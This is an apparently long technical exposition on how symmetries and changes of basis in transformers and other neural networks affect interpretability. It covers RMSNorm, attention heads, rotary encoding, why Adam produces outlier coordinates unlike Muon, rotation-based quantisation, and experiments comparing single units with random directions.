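All layers must share the same Q because each block adds its output to what is already in the stream, and the sum is meaningless if the two use different bases. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models by deleting rows and columns of their matrices, uses a different rotation for each block. It therefore needs an extra matrix on the path that carries the stream from one block to the next, to convert between the two bases.

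*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) shows when the blocks themselves can do that conversion. A linear block computes h + Wh = (I + W)h, where I is the identity matrix. We can replace I + W with M_2(I + W)M_1⁻¹, for any invertible M_1 and M_2, by changing only W, so each layer can have its own basis despite the addition. If the block contains a nonlinearity, it can't produce the linear correction that the addition would need, so the only possible change of basis is one shared by all layers.

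The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, but they are the same at every depth, so directions at different depths can be compared. If a direction after layer 5 is at an angle of 20 degrees to a direction after layer 20, that angle is the same in every rotated version of the model. In a stack of purely linear layers with a free choice of basis for each, the angle would depend on the bases chosen, so the comparison would be meaningless.

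Without normalisation, the weights could be adjusted to compensate for any invertible linear map of the stream. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The root mean square is proportional to the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it.

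Stretching and shearing can change a vector's length. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same length, but the shear applied earlier gave them different lengths. RMSNorm would then divide them by different numbers, and no single matrix applied afterwards could correct for both. This is why RMSNorm reduces the allowed changes of basis in the residual stream from all invertible maps to rotations.

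Scaling each coordinate by a different amount and then rotating is not the same as rotating first and then scaling. Since applying the gains is a linear operation, we can fold them into the next matrix before we rotate. If the gains are the entries of a diagonal matrix G and the reading matrix is W, we replace W with WG and set all the gains to 1. The model computes the same function as before, and the order of scaling and rotating no longer matters. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the derivation for a model whose gains have been folded in this way.

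LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries. This removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), and only rotations that map that direction to itself or its opposite commute with the subtraction. LayerNorm therefore singles out one direction, but not the axis of any unit, since (1, 1, …, 1) makes the same angle with every axis. *SliceGPT* avoids the restriction by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The entries of each output then average zero, so the subtraction in LayerNorm changes nothing and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm.

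The converted model computes the same function, but it can behave differently under further training. The *Atlas* points out that the original LayerNorm removes anything a weight update adds along (1, 1, …, 1). In the converted model, the same update changes the vector's length, which affects the output of every later RMSNorm.

Elhage and colleagues tested the rotation on a transformer they had trained with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector. They multiplied all the matrices that touch the residual stream by a random rotation or its reverse. The unrotated model had a test loss of about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error). Rotations tended to increase the loss, but only by tiny amounts, much less than the differences between training runs with different random seeds. The finished model therefore works almost as well after rotation, despite rounding errors in the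 computer's arithmetic, which the algebra ignores. Training may still favour some axes.

**Values.** An attention head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors v_j by an output matrix before adding it to the stream. Attention is nonlinear in how it computes the weights p_j, but the values pass through it linearly:

p_1 Mv_1 + p_2 Mv_2 + … = M(p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + …).

We can therefore apply any invertible M to the values and M⁻¹ to the output matrix. Each head has its own attention weights, so M can't mix the values of two heads. *GaugeQuant* notes that heads sharing one set of values must also use the same M.

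**Queries and keys.** An attention head uses its queries and keys only to compute the inner product ⟨q, k⟩, as in the word-vector case. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states that we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix A and the keys by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, including their biases, without changing any attention score.

Even the angle between two queries is then arbitrary. For example, the perpendicular queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores of 2 and 3 with the key (2, 3). If A is the shear that adds the second coordinate to the first, the queries become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The key becomes (2, 1), and the scores are still 2 and 3. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude more generally that a fixed measure of angle or length gives no information about the model's function at these points in the network,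 although it can in the residual stream.

**Queries and keys with rotary position encoding.** Many language models encode the distance between two tokens by rotating their queries and keys. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) groups the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. If R is the combined rotation for the distance between two tokens, the score for query q and key k is qᵀRk.

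After the change of basis, the score is qᵀAᵀR(A⁻¹)ᵀk. This equals qᵀRk at every distance only if A commutes with all the turns, meaning that the order in which we apply them makes no difference. Within one plane, the only invertible maps that commute with the turns are turns themselves (without reflections) and uniform scalings, and A can't mix planes that turn at different speeds. We can therefore choose only one angle and one scaling factor per plane, with the keys scaled by the inverse factor. Yao and colleagues derive this result and add that there is more freedom if two planes turn at the same speed.

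In such a head, a single query coordinate is still arbitrary because we can rotate it into its partner, but the plane they span is not. A claim that the head uses its slowest plane to carry some piece of information therefore holds in every equivalent version of the model, while a claim about one coordinate of that plane does not. The difference also matters in practice. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) describes an optimiser that takes symmetries into account, which reached 97.7 percent accuracy on a small test task with the smaller rotary symmetry and 95.5 percent with a generic rotation.

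The next table shows how many numbers we can choose independently in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and whose heads have 128 each.

| Part | Changes that preserve the function | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons with GELU | Reordering | 0 |
| Gated MLP neurons | Reordering, and scaling by any non-zero number | 1 per neuron |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | One rotation, shared by all layers | 8,386,560 |
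| Values | Any invertible map | 16,384 per set of values |
| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible map | 16,384 per set of keys |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | A turn and a scaling in each plane | 128 per set of keys |

### Adding, copying and rescaling units

The criterion of Godfrey and colleagues covers changes of basis that work for any surrounding weights. Particular weights can allow further changes, even with a nonlinearity. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study these further changes in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They show that a broad class of function-preserving changes only adds, duplicates or rescales hidden units, or reverses one of these steps.

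Duplicating a unit is enough to make ablation results ambiguous. Suppose a ReLU unit has the value 1 for some picture and an output weight of 6. We can replace it with two identical copies whose output weights are 2 and 4. Removing the original unit lowers the output by 6, but removing the first copy lowers it by only 2. We could also choose weights of 10 and −4, so that removing the first copy lowers the output by 10 and removing the second raises it by 4. In all these versions, the units have the same label and the network computes the same function.

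Added units can be even more misleading. A new unit with an output weight of zero can respond to anything, such as dogs, without affecting the output. Two copies of a unit with output weights of 1 and −1 can do the same, because their contributions cancel. Ablating one of them would change the output and suggest that the network relies on it, although the pair contributes nothing.

These examples involve spare units, and one might expect the ambiguity to disappear in a network that has none. It doesn't always. ReLU satisfies

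ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z,

so a unit and its mirror image, which is active on exactly the opposite inputs, differ only by a linear function. If the linear functions of several units cancel, we can flip all of them at once. For instance,

ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2) + ReLU(−x_1 − x_2) = ReLU(−x_1) + ReLU(−x_2) + ReLU(x_1 + x_2).

For the input (1, −3), the left side is 1 + 0 + 2 and the right side is 0 + 3 + 0. Both networks have three units and compute the same function, but each unit in the first is active when its counterpart in the second is inactive. The identity also holds for GELU and SiLU. Godfrey's criterion does not include this change, because the change works only when the three linear functions add up to zero.

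The two networks share the boundaries at which their units switch on or off. A ReLU unit makes the function bend along the boundary where its pre-activation is zero, and anyone who can query the network can detect the bend. To find the bend's strength, Theiss and colleagues multiply each unit's output weights by the length of its incoming weight vector, bias included, and add up the results for all units that share the boundary. If the total is not zero, they call the boundary's class of units essential, and they prove that every equivalent network has at least one unit from that class. A linear network's function has no bends, so it can't be used to identify individual units in this way.

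The remaining freedom also affects measurements that do not depend on single units. Researchers often compare networks using a similarity matrix, which contains the inner products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. Rotation does not change this matrix, but adding, copying and rescaling units does. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU units on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The solutions fell into two families, which computed different functions and had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. The researchers then took a network from one family, added a unit with an output weight of zero, copied it and rescaled both copies. This made the network's similarity matrix more like that of the other family without changing its output for any input.

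With enough spare units, we can bring the matrix's correlation with any chosen reference matrix as close to 1 or −1 as we like, provided that none of the P inputs is redundant in a certain linear sense (which is typical for a modest number of images). This takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units more than the smallest network that computes the function, or 44 extra units for ten images. Such networks can exist, but ordinary training need not produce anything like them. Theiss and colleagues do not claim to have found every change that preserves the function, and they do not consider the further changes that are possible when several hidden layers compensate for one another.

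Choosing the equivalent weights with the smallest sum of squares can remove much of the ambiguity. A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an output weight of 4 has a sum of 1 + 16 = 17. Doubling the first and halving the second gives 4 + 4 = 8, which is the minimum, so this rule fixes the unit's scale. It also eliminates units that contribute nothing, because their weights only add to the sum. Under some further conditions, which the XOR networks satisfy, Theiss and colleagues prove that all solutions with the smallest sum have the same similarity matrix, however many units they have.

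Even this rule does not fix the number of units. Two copies, each with an incoming weight and an output weight of about 1.41, together produce the same output as the single unit with weights of 2 and 2, and the squared weights add up to 8 in both cases.

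## Can training favour axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary?

We can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the model's outputs. If training also favoured no particular axes, the stream's coordinates would look like coordinates along randomly chosen axes, and any large feature would spread over all of them. A random direction of length one in d dimensions has coordinates of typical size 1/√d. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of strength 36 would therefore add or subtract about 1 at each coordinate.

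Tim Dettmers, who worked on running large language models at low numerical precision, found that certain coordinates in trained models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Something about training must therefore favour the axes of single units.

### A test for unusual axes

In their 2023 study of the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues reproduced these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They ran it on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each and counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such coordinates.

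The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used a measure that doesn't need one. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For numbers x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average of

((x − μ)/σ)⁴.

Because of the fourth power, a few extreme values can raise the kurtosis a lot. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis", which is 0 for a Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis of the 1,280 coordinates of each token's activation vector, then averaged it over many tokens.

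We can pick a random direction by drawing each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian, then scaling the vector to length one. This favours no direction, because the distribution of Gaussian vectors drawn this way stays the same under any rotation. If every feature has a random direction, the activation vector is a weighted sum of such vectors. Sums of independent Gaussian numbers are Gaussian, so the coordinates of the activation vector should look like draws from a single Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3.

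For example, a vector with 1,279 coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, plus one coordinate equal to 20, has a kurtosis of about 74. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates, which now have a typical size of 1.15, and the kurtosis drops to about 3. Likewise, the kurtosis of the real activations was far above 3 in the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

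A high kurtosis shows that the axes differ from random directions, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a difference. If each coordinate had its own feature, and the strengths of those features for a given input followed a Gaussian, the kurtosis would be 3 even though every axis was special. Elhage and colleagues thought this unlikely because they expected many features to be absent from most inputs.

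The number of coordinates, d, also limits how high kurtosis can go. If one coordinate contains nearly all of a vector's length, the kurtosis is close to d, so values from models of different widths are not directly comparable.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, because it doesn't treat all directions alike. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with the single-gain RMSNorm described earlier, which treats all directions alike. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so the outliers didn't depend on LayerNorm.

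Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding errors instead. Adding a small number to a large one in floating point loses some digits of the small number, so a network might do better by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If the finished model relied on this, rotating it should have hurt its predictions, but as we saw earlier, the loss barely changed.

Rounding could still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing. This separates the stream's axes, in which the model adds up its layers' outputs, from the layers' axes, in which the weights are expressed. The two sets normally coincide. In the other, each read and each write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a set of axes.

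| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's axes | Kurtosis in the layers' axes |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | Same axes as the stream |
| One shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as without rotation |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

Both models predicted text as well as the original, so transformers don't need special axes in the residual stream to train well. The outliers appeared in the layers' axes, whereas rounding errors in the sums would favour the stream's axes. The outliers were also much weaker when each layer had its own axes, which suggests that large outliers develop only when many layers share the same axes.

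The remaining possible explanation was Adam, the optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the weights. (For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased.) Adam rescales the change to each weight separately, and the weights are defined relative to the layers' axes, so Adam fits the pattern in the table. But Elhage and colleagues had not trained a model with a different optimiser. They had ruled out the other mechanisms they could think of, and they acknowledged that they might have missed one.

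### Replacing Adam

A small replication in 2024 added the missing comparison by training the same 12-million-parameter transformer on synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, or in this case a small multiple of a running average of recent gradients. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 during training with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD.

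SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, so insufficient training can't explain why the SGD model developed no outliers. However, this was one very small model, and besides depending on the axes, Adam also takes much larger steps than SGD for weights with small gradients. To find out which difference matters, we need to look at the two update rules.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

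Take the linear network W_2W_1 from earlier and its rotated version, with weights QW_1 and W_2Q⁻¹. If the gradient for W_1 is G, the gradient for the rotated matrix is QG. Gradient descent with step size η then gives

QW_1 − ηQG = Q(W_1 − ηG),

which is the rotated version of the updated original. The same is true of W_2, so the two networks still compute the same function after one step, and after any number of steps. We say that gradient descent is equivariant under rotation, meaning that its result rotates along with its starting point.

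The earlier argument about word vectors relied on training being equally likely to produce any rotated version of them. Equivariance justifies this. If the optimiser is equivariant and the starting weights come from a Gaussian, which favours no direction, then every rotation of the trained network is equally likely. This holds only for rotations. If we apply a general invertible map M, the gradient for MW_1 is (M⁻¹)ᵀG, whereas equivariance would require MG. The two agree for every G only if MᵀM is the identity, which makes M a rotation.

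Adam has two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Squaring each component doesn't commute with rotation. If the gradient is (3, 1), squaring gives (9, 1), and rotating that by 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (5.66, 7.07). Rotating first gives (1.41, 2.83), and squaring that gives (2, 8).

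The effect is easiest to see at the first step, when each running average (after a standard correction) is based on one gradient. Adam then divides every entry of the gradient by its own absolute value, which leaves only the sign. In the original network, the gradient (3, 1) leads to a step along (1, 1), which changes both weights by the same amount. In the rotated network, the gradient (1.41, 2.83) also leads to a step along (1, 1), but in the original axes this step is along (1.41, 0), so it in effect changes only the first weight.

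Adam's exact symmetries are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, much like the symmetries of the nonlinearities we looked at earlier. This is because Adam applies a nonlinear operation to each coordinate of the gradient, just as those nonlinearities act on each coordinate of the activation vector.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) describes exactly which optimisers respect rotation, among those that use only the current gradient G. Their updates must have the form G·H(GᵀG), where H can be any matrix that depends only on GᵀG. Rotating the gradient by Q leaves GᵀG unchanged, because (QG)ᵀ(QG) = GᵀG, so the update also rotates by Q.

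Some optimisers much more elaborate than gradient descent are also equivariant under rotation. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, factors its averaged gradient matrix as AΣBᵀ, where A and B have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each pair of directions. It then sets all the non-zero singular values to one, which gives the update ABᵀ. Rotating the gradient by Q replaces A with QA, so the update becomes QABᵀ. Shampoo, which rescales gradients with full matrices instead of one number per weight, is also equivariant.

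### Two copies of the same network

Singh tested the distinction on the task of recovering a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from a limited number of measurements, each a random weighted sum of its entries. Infinitely many matrices fit such measurements perfectly, so the optimiser determines which one the model learns. The model was a product of two matrices, with the same rotational freedom as a linear hidden layer.

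Four of the nine optimisers are equivariant: gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and scalar-Adam, a variant of Adam that divides all gradients by one shared number. The other five treat coordinates separately: Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor. At each optimiser's best learning rate, the worst run in the equivariant group had a relative error of 0.313, and the best run in the other group had 0.337. The average error was 0.570 for Adam and 0.201 for scalar-Adam.

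The groups didn't always separate this cleanly. On larger matrices, Shampoo with a fixed setting often did worse than Adam, and signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decreased over a long enough period. Dependence on the axes also explains only part of Adam's error. Singh tried a version of Adam that pools its squared gradients to remove this dependence but still gives different rows of a matrix different step sizes. Its error was 0.461, which closes about 30 percent of the gap to scalar-Adam. The rest of the gap comes from the uneven step sizes.

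A second experiment is closer to the question about hidden units. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Before training, he rotated the queries and keys of each attention head in one copy, which left the function it computed unchanged. Both copies then saw the same data in the same order. To measure the effect of rounding errors, he also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million.

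After one step with Adam, the outputs of the rotated pair differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the slightly perturbed pair. By the end of training, the matrix that determines the attention scores differed by 56 percent between the two copies. Rotating queries and keys together doesn't change that matrix, so Adam had found two different solutions, rather than one solution in different coordinates. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pair stayed as close as rounding allowed. With Muon, the rotated pair drifted apart later in training, but the perturbed pair drifted apart by the same amount.

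The axes can affect what kind of function a network learns. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a small ReLU network to separate two classes of points in a plane, where the best boundary is bent. Adam learned a bent boundary, while gradient descent learned a straight one. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's. They proved this for a simplified version of Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients, and found similar behaviour in experiments with Adam itself.

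These results show that Adam's solutions depend on the axes, but not that Adam produces outliers. The example with the gradient (3, 1) even seems to suggest the opposite, because Adam's first step changed both coordinates equally, while gradient descent changed the first more than the second.

### Running Adam in different axes

The most direct way to test whether the outliers come from the axes Adam uses is to run it along different ones. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with an optimiser they built called OrthoAdam. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back before changing the weights. It still adapts its step sizes as Adam does, but along the rotated axes instead of those of the hidden units.

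They compared optimisers on a 130-million-parameter language model with the GPT-2 architecture. All five runs in the table used RMSNorm with a single gain and a modified softmax in the attention heads. Softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1; the modified version lets them add up to less, so a head can ignore every token. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

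| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity. This is better evidence than the comparison with SGD, because the two versions of Adam train at about the same speed and differ mainly in their axes. The result also held in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, where OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the kurtosis for tokens after the first from about 352 to 3.0.

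Normalisation gains can also produce outliers. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but went back to an RMSNorm with one gain per coordinate, kurtosis rose to 381. With LayerNorm it was 188. We can fold such gains into the next matrix after training, but during training each gain is a weight on one coordinate, so the gains favour the standard axes under any optimiser. Elhage and colleagues had found outliers with Adam and a single gain, so Adam and per-coordinate gains can each produce them without the other.

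Restoring the standard softmax also raised kurtosis, to 323. This is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores, not on the coordinates of the stream.

It is also unclear how Adam's dependence on the axes produces a few very large coordinates. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models acted on the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have given those weights relatively large updates, but this doesn't explain what starts the process. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) provides some evidence. In a 130-million-parameter model, kurtosis grew less with a lower learning rate, with an optimiser that doesn't rescale each weight separately, or with an ε of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸. When ε is large compared with the gradients, Adam divides all of them by nearly the same number and behaves more like SGD.

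### Language models trained with Muon

If Adam's separate treatment of coordinates causes outliers, Muon should reduce them. This matters for current models because developers now use Muon to train production-scale language models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of this from DeepSeek, the GLM-5 team and others.

The most informative measurements come from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and measured excess kurtosis:

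| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for all layers, including the embeddings | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, single-gain RMSNorm and an embedding projection | 0.04 |

Switching most of the model to Muon hardly helped. The embeddings, which write each token's first vector to the stream, were still trained with an optimiser that depends on the axes, and the normalisation layers still had one gain per coordinate. The recipe in the last row changes both parts. It uses a single gain, and it adds a learned matrix after the embeddings, and another before the output layer, that can spread any large coordinate over the others. With only one of these two changes, excess kurtosis was still above 60. Park and colleagues suggest that once outliers form anywhere in the network, they propagate through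 the rest of it, which fits the earlier finding that shared axes are needed for large outliers. The full recipe still prevented outliers in a longer run on a trillion tokens.

Models trained with Muon commonly still use Adam for the embeddings, because it takes less compute and seems to work better. So we can't infer from the use of Muon alone that a language model's residual stream has no special axes.

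Evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models tuned with Adam and with Muon on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. Training before fine-tuning may already have created outliers, which an equivariant optimiser has no particular tendency to remove.

Ruan and colleagues also found that models trained with Muon spread their activations more evenly over many perpendicular directions. They measured this with effective rank, which is the same in every rotated basis, so it can't be used to determine whether any of those directions lie along the axes of hidden units.

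### Penalties on individual weights

Researchers can also favour particular axes deliberately, by adding a penalty to the loss that depends on the choice of axes. An L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values, is one example. The vectors (√2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same length, but their absolute values add up to about 1.41 and 2, so the L1 penalty is lower for the one that lies along an axis. Ordinary weight decay doesn't favour any axis, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which a rotation preserves.

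Unequal weight decay has a similar effect. If we penalise the square of the second coordinate twice as heavily as that of the first, the penalty is 2 for (1.41, 0), 3 for (1, 1) and 4 for (0, 1.41).

A penalty can favour axes that don't match the features we have in mind. The next table compares four versions of the dog-and-snow network, all of which compute 2x_1 + x_2.

| Version | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
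|---|---|---|
| One unit for dogs, one for snow | 7 | 5 |
| The same network, rotated by 45 degrees | 7 | 5.66 |
| One unit computes 2x_1 + x_2, the other is unused | 6 | 4 |
| The same network, rotated by 45 degrees | 6 | 5.66 |

Rotating a network leaves the sum of its squared weights unchanged, but it can change the sum of their absolute values, which is the L1 penalty. Between the two unrotated networks, the L1 penalty favours the one whose only active unit mixes dogs and snow, because the output needs only their weighted sum and keeping them apart takes an extra connection.

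A stronger measure is to force most weights to be exactly zero. The number of zero weights also depends on the axes. In the original dog-and-snow network, two of the four weights in W_1 are zero, and after the 45-degree rotation none are. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained under such a constraint. For a set of simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit severely impaired the model at its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Models with sparser weights also had sparser residual-stream activations, although the constraint applied only to weights.

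*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models had an explanation that passed the researchers' checks, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model used for comparison.

These results are stronger evidence than high kurtosis that axes carry meaning, because they concern what the parts of a model do. But they come from models whose training made the axes matter and also made the models somewhat worse at modelling language. We can't assume that the units of an ordinary transformer are equally informative.

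### Why engineers rotate models before compressing them

Outlier coordinates are a problem for quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and the largest number in a group usually determines the spacing between those values.

Suppose we round the vector (28, 1, −1, 1) to multiples of a fixed step, from −7 to 7 steps. The step has to be 4 to accommodate the 28, so the other three numbers all become zero. Now rotate the vector first, using the matrix with rows

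½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

The rotated vector is (14.5, 12.5, 14.5, 14.5), so the rounding step can shrink to about 2.07. Rounding gives (14.5, 12.43, 14.5, 14.5), and reversing the rotation gives (27.96, 1.04, −1.04, 1.04). All four numbers are close to their original values, although most vectors would not be recovered this closely.

In a language model, engineers can build the rotation of the residual stream into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs, but rotating the MLP neurons takes an extra operation on each run. When Park and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of their Adam-trained model to 4 bits without rotation, its perplexity rose to 14,476, which made it useless. With QuaRot, a rotation-based method, perplexity was 16.6, and with SpinQuant, which learns its rotations, it was 14.9. Their outlier-free model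 had a perplexity of 45.9 after simple rounding and 13.7 with SpinQuant, so it also benefited from rotation, but much less.

### Unusual axes and meaningful axes

An axis can be statistically unusual without carrying any information about the input. Imagine two networks with 1,280 coordinates each. In the first, one coordinate is 22 for every input, and the rest vary like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, every coordinate represents its own feature, and each input has 13 features, each with a strength of 1. The kurtosis is about 98 in the first network and 96 in the second, so the kurtosis test can't distinguish a network whose units we could all label from one with an outlier that is the same for every input.

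The outliers in real language models seem to have more in common with the first network. Kaul and colleagues found them in the same coordinates whatever text the model was reading, and hypothesised that they are artefacts of the optimiser and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input. *S2D* (2026), a paper on training models that are easier to quantise, makes the related argument that the dominant directions in weight matrices encode meaningful information, while their extreme magnitudes are mostly a by-product of optimisation.

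Models trained without outliers can still perform well, which supports part of this view. Earlier work had linked the most extreme values to attention sinks, where a head puts most of its attention on an unimportant token, such as the first one, when it has nothing useful to do. Park and colleagues found that their outlier-free model still had attention sinks.

However, a model that already has outliers may depend on them, so being able to rotate them away doesn't mean that we can delete them. Suppose that the constant coordinate in the first imaginary network has an output weight of 0.1. It then adds 2.2 to every output, and later layers may have adapted to this. Setting the coordinate to zero would change every output, even though its value is the same for every input. Rotating the network would do no harm, because the same 2.2 would then come from many coordinates together.

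## Are single units easier to interpret than random directions?

A linear architecture gives no reason for units to be more meaningful than other directions, and ReLU fixes the axes without guaranteeing that anything meaningful lies along them. Researchers have therefore compared units with random directions experimentally. The two best-known comparisons, from 2013 and 2017, reached opposite conclusions.

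### Looking at the top images

Szegedy and colleagues started with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used the search described earlier to find the top images for single units and for random directions, then looked at what each set had in common. The top images for one unit shared a lower round stroke, and those for another shared a diagonal straight stroke. Random directions gave similar results. For example, the top images for one direction shared a loop at the lower left.

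They repeated this with AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, using ImageNet photographs. Again, the top images for a random direction seemed to belong together as much as those for a unit. They concluded that the standard basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the semantic information lies in the space as a whole.

This result probably arises because the late layers of a classifier group similar images together. Suppose a network maps each digit to its own tight cluster of activation vectors. For almost any direction, one of the ten clusters lies further along it than the others, so the images furthest along it all show the same digit. This would happen whether or not the axes were special. The rotation argument can't explain the result, because the networks were nonlinear (AlexNet, for example, uses ReLU).

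Judging by eye also leaves a lot of room for interpretation, because a description that uses "or" can fit many sets of digits. One unit was described as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke".

### Scoring units against labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human judge with a score. They combined several labelled image collections to test 1,197 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to an exact region of an image, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. The method is an earlier version of the one behind the "airplane" label. A unit is highly active where its value is in the top 0.5 percent of its values. The score is the area where the unit is highly active and the concept is present, divided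 by the area where either is true.

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. The threshold is low, since a unit's regions and a concept's regions with the same total area need to share only about 8 percent of it. But it is well above chance, because two unrelated sets of regions that each cover 0.5 percent of the images would score about 0.0025.

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated each unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, the raters agreed with earlier human-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. For these 194, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, and a second group of raters accepted 91 percent of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the raters accepted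 only 37 percent of the automatic labels, partly because the collection had few suitable low-level concepts.

In their main experiment, Bau and colleagues multiplied the activation vectors of the same 256 units by a random rotation matrix and scored the new coordinates in the same way. If meaningful concepts lie along most directions, as the 2013 result suggested, the rotation should change which concepts are matched but not how many. If training aligns concepts with units, the number should fall. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. When they tried partial rotations, which turn the axes only some of the way, the number fell further as the rotation increased.

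The next layer could undo this rotation, so we can't infer from a network's accuracy how many of its units match a concept. One version of a network can have five times as many matching units as another that is equally accurate.

### Why the two experiments can disagree

Coherent top images are weaker evidence than a match with a labelled concept. For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 pictures, 10 show a dog in snow, 90 a dog without snow, 90 snow without a dog, and 810 neither. One unit is 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for snow. The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) has the value 1.41 for a dog in snow and 0.71 for either alone, so its top 10 images all show a dog in snow, although it also has a positive value for 180 pictures that don't.

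The top ten pictures for the diagonal all show dogs in snow, so someone who looked only at these would find the direction at least as easy to label as the dog unit. But the other 90 of its top 100 pictures come from a tie between dogs without snow and snow without dogs. If we break the tie at random, about 55 of the top 100 contain a dog.

| | Top 10 pictures | Dogs among top 100 | Score for "dog" |
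|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | All dogs | 100 | 1.00 |
| Diagonal direction | All dogs in snow | About 55 | About 0.38 |

With only two units, the diagonal still passes the 0.04 threshold. A random direction in AlexNet's layer mixes 256 units, so it is likely to match any one concept much less well. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their method has a related limit, because the top images do not explain how a unit or direction behaves on other inputs.

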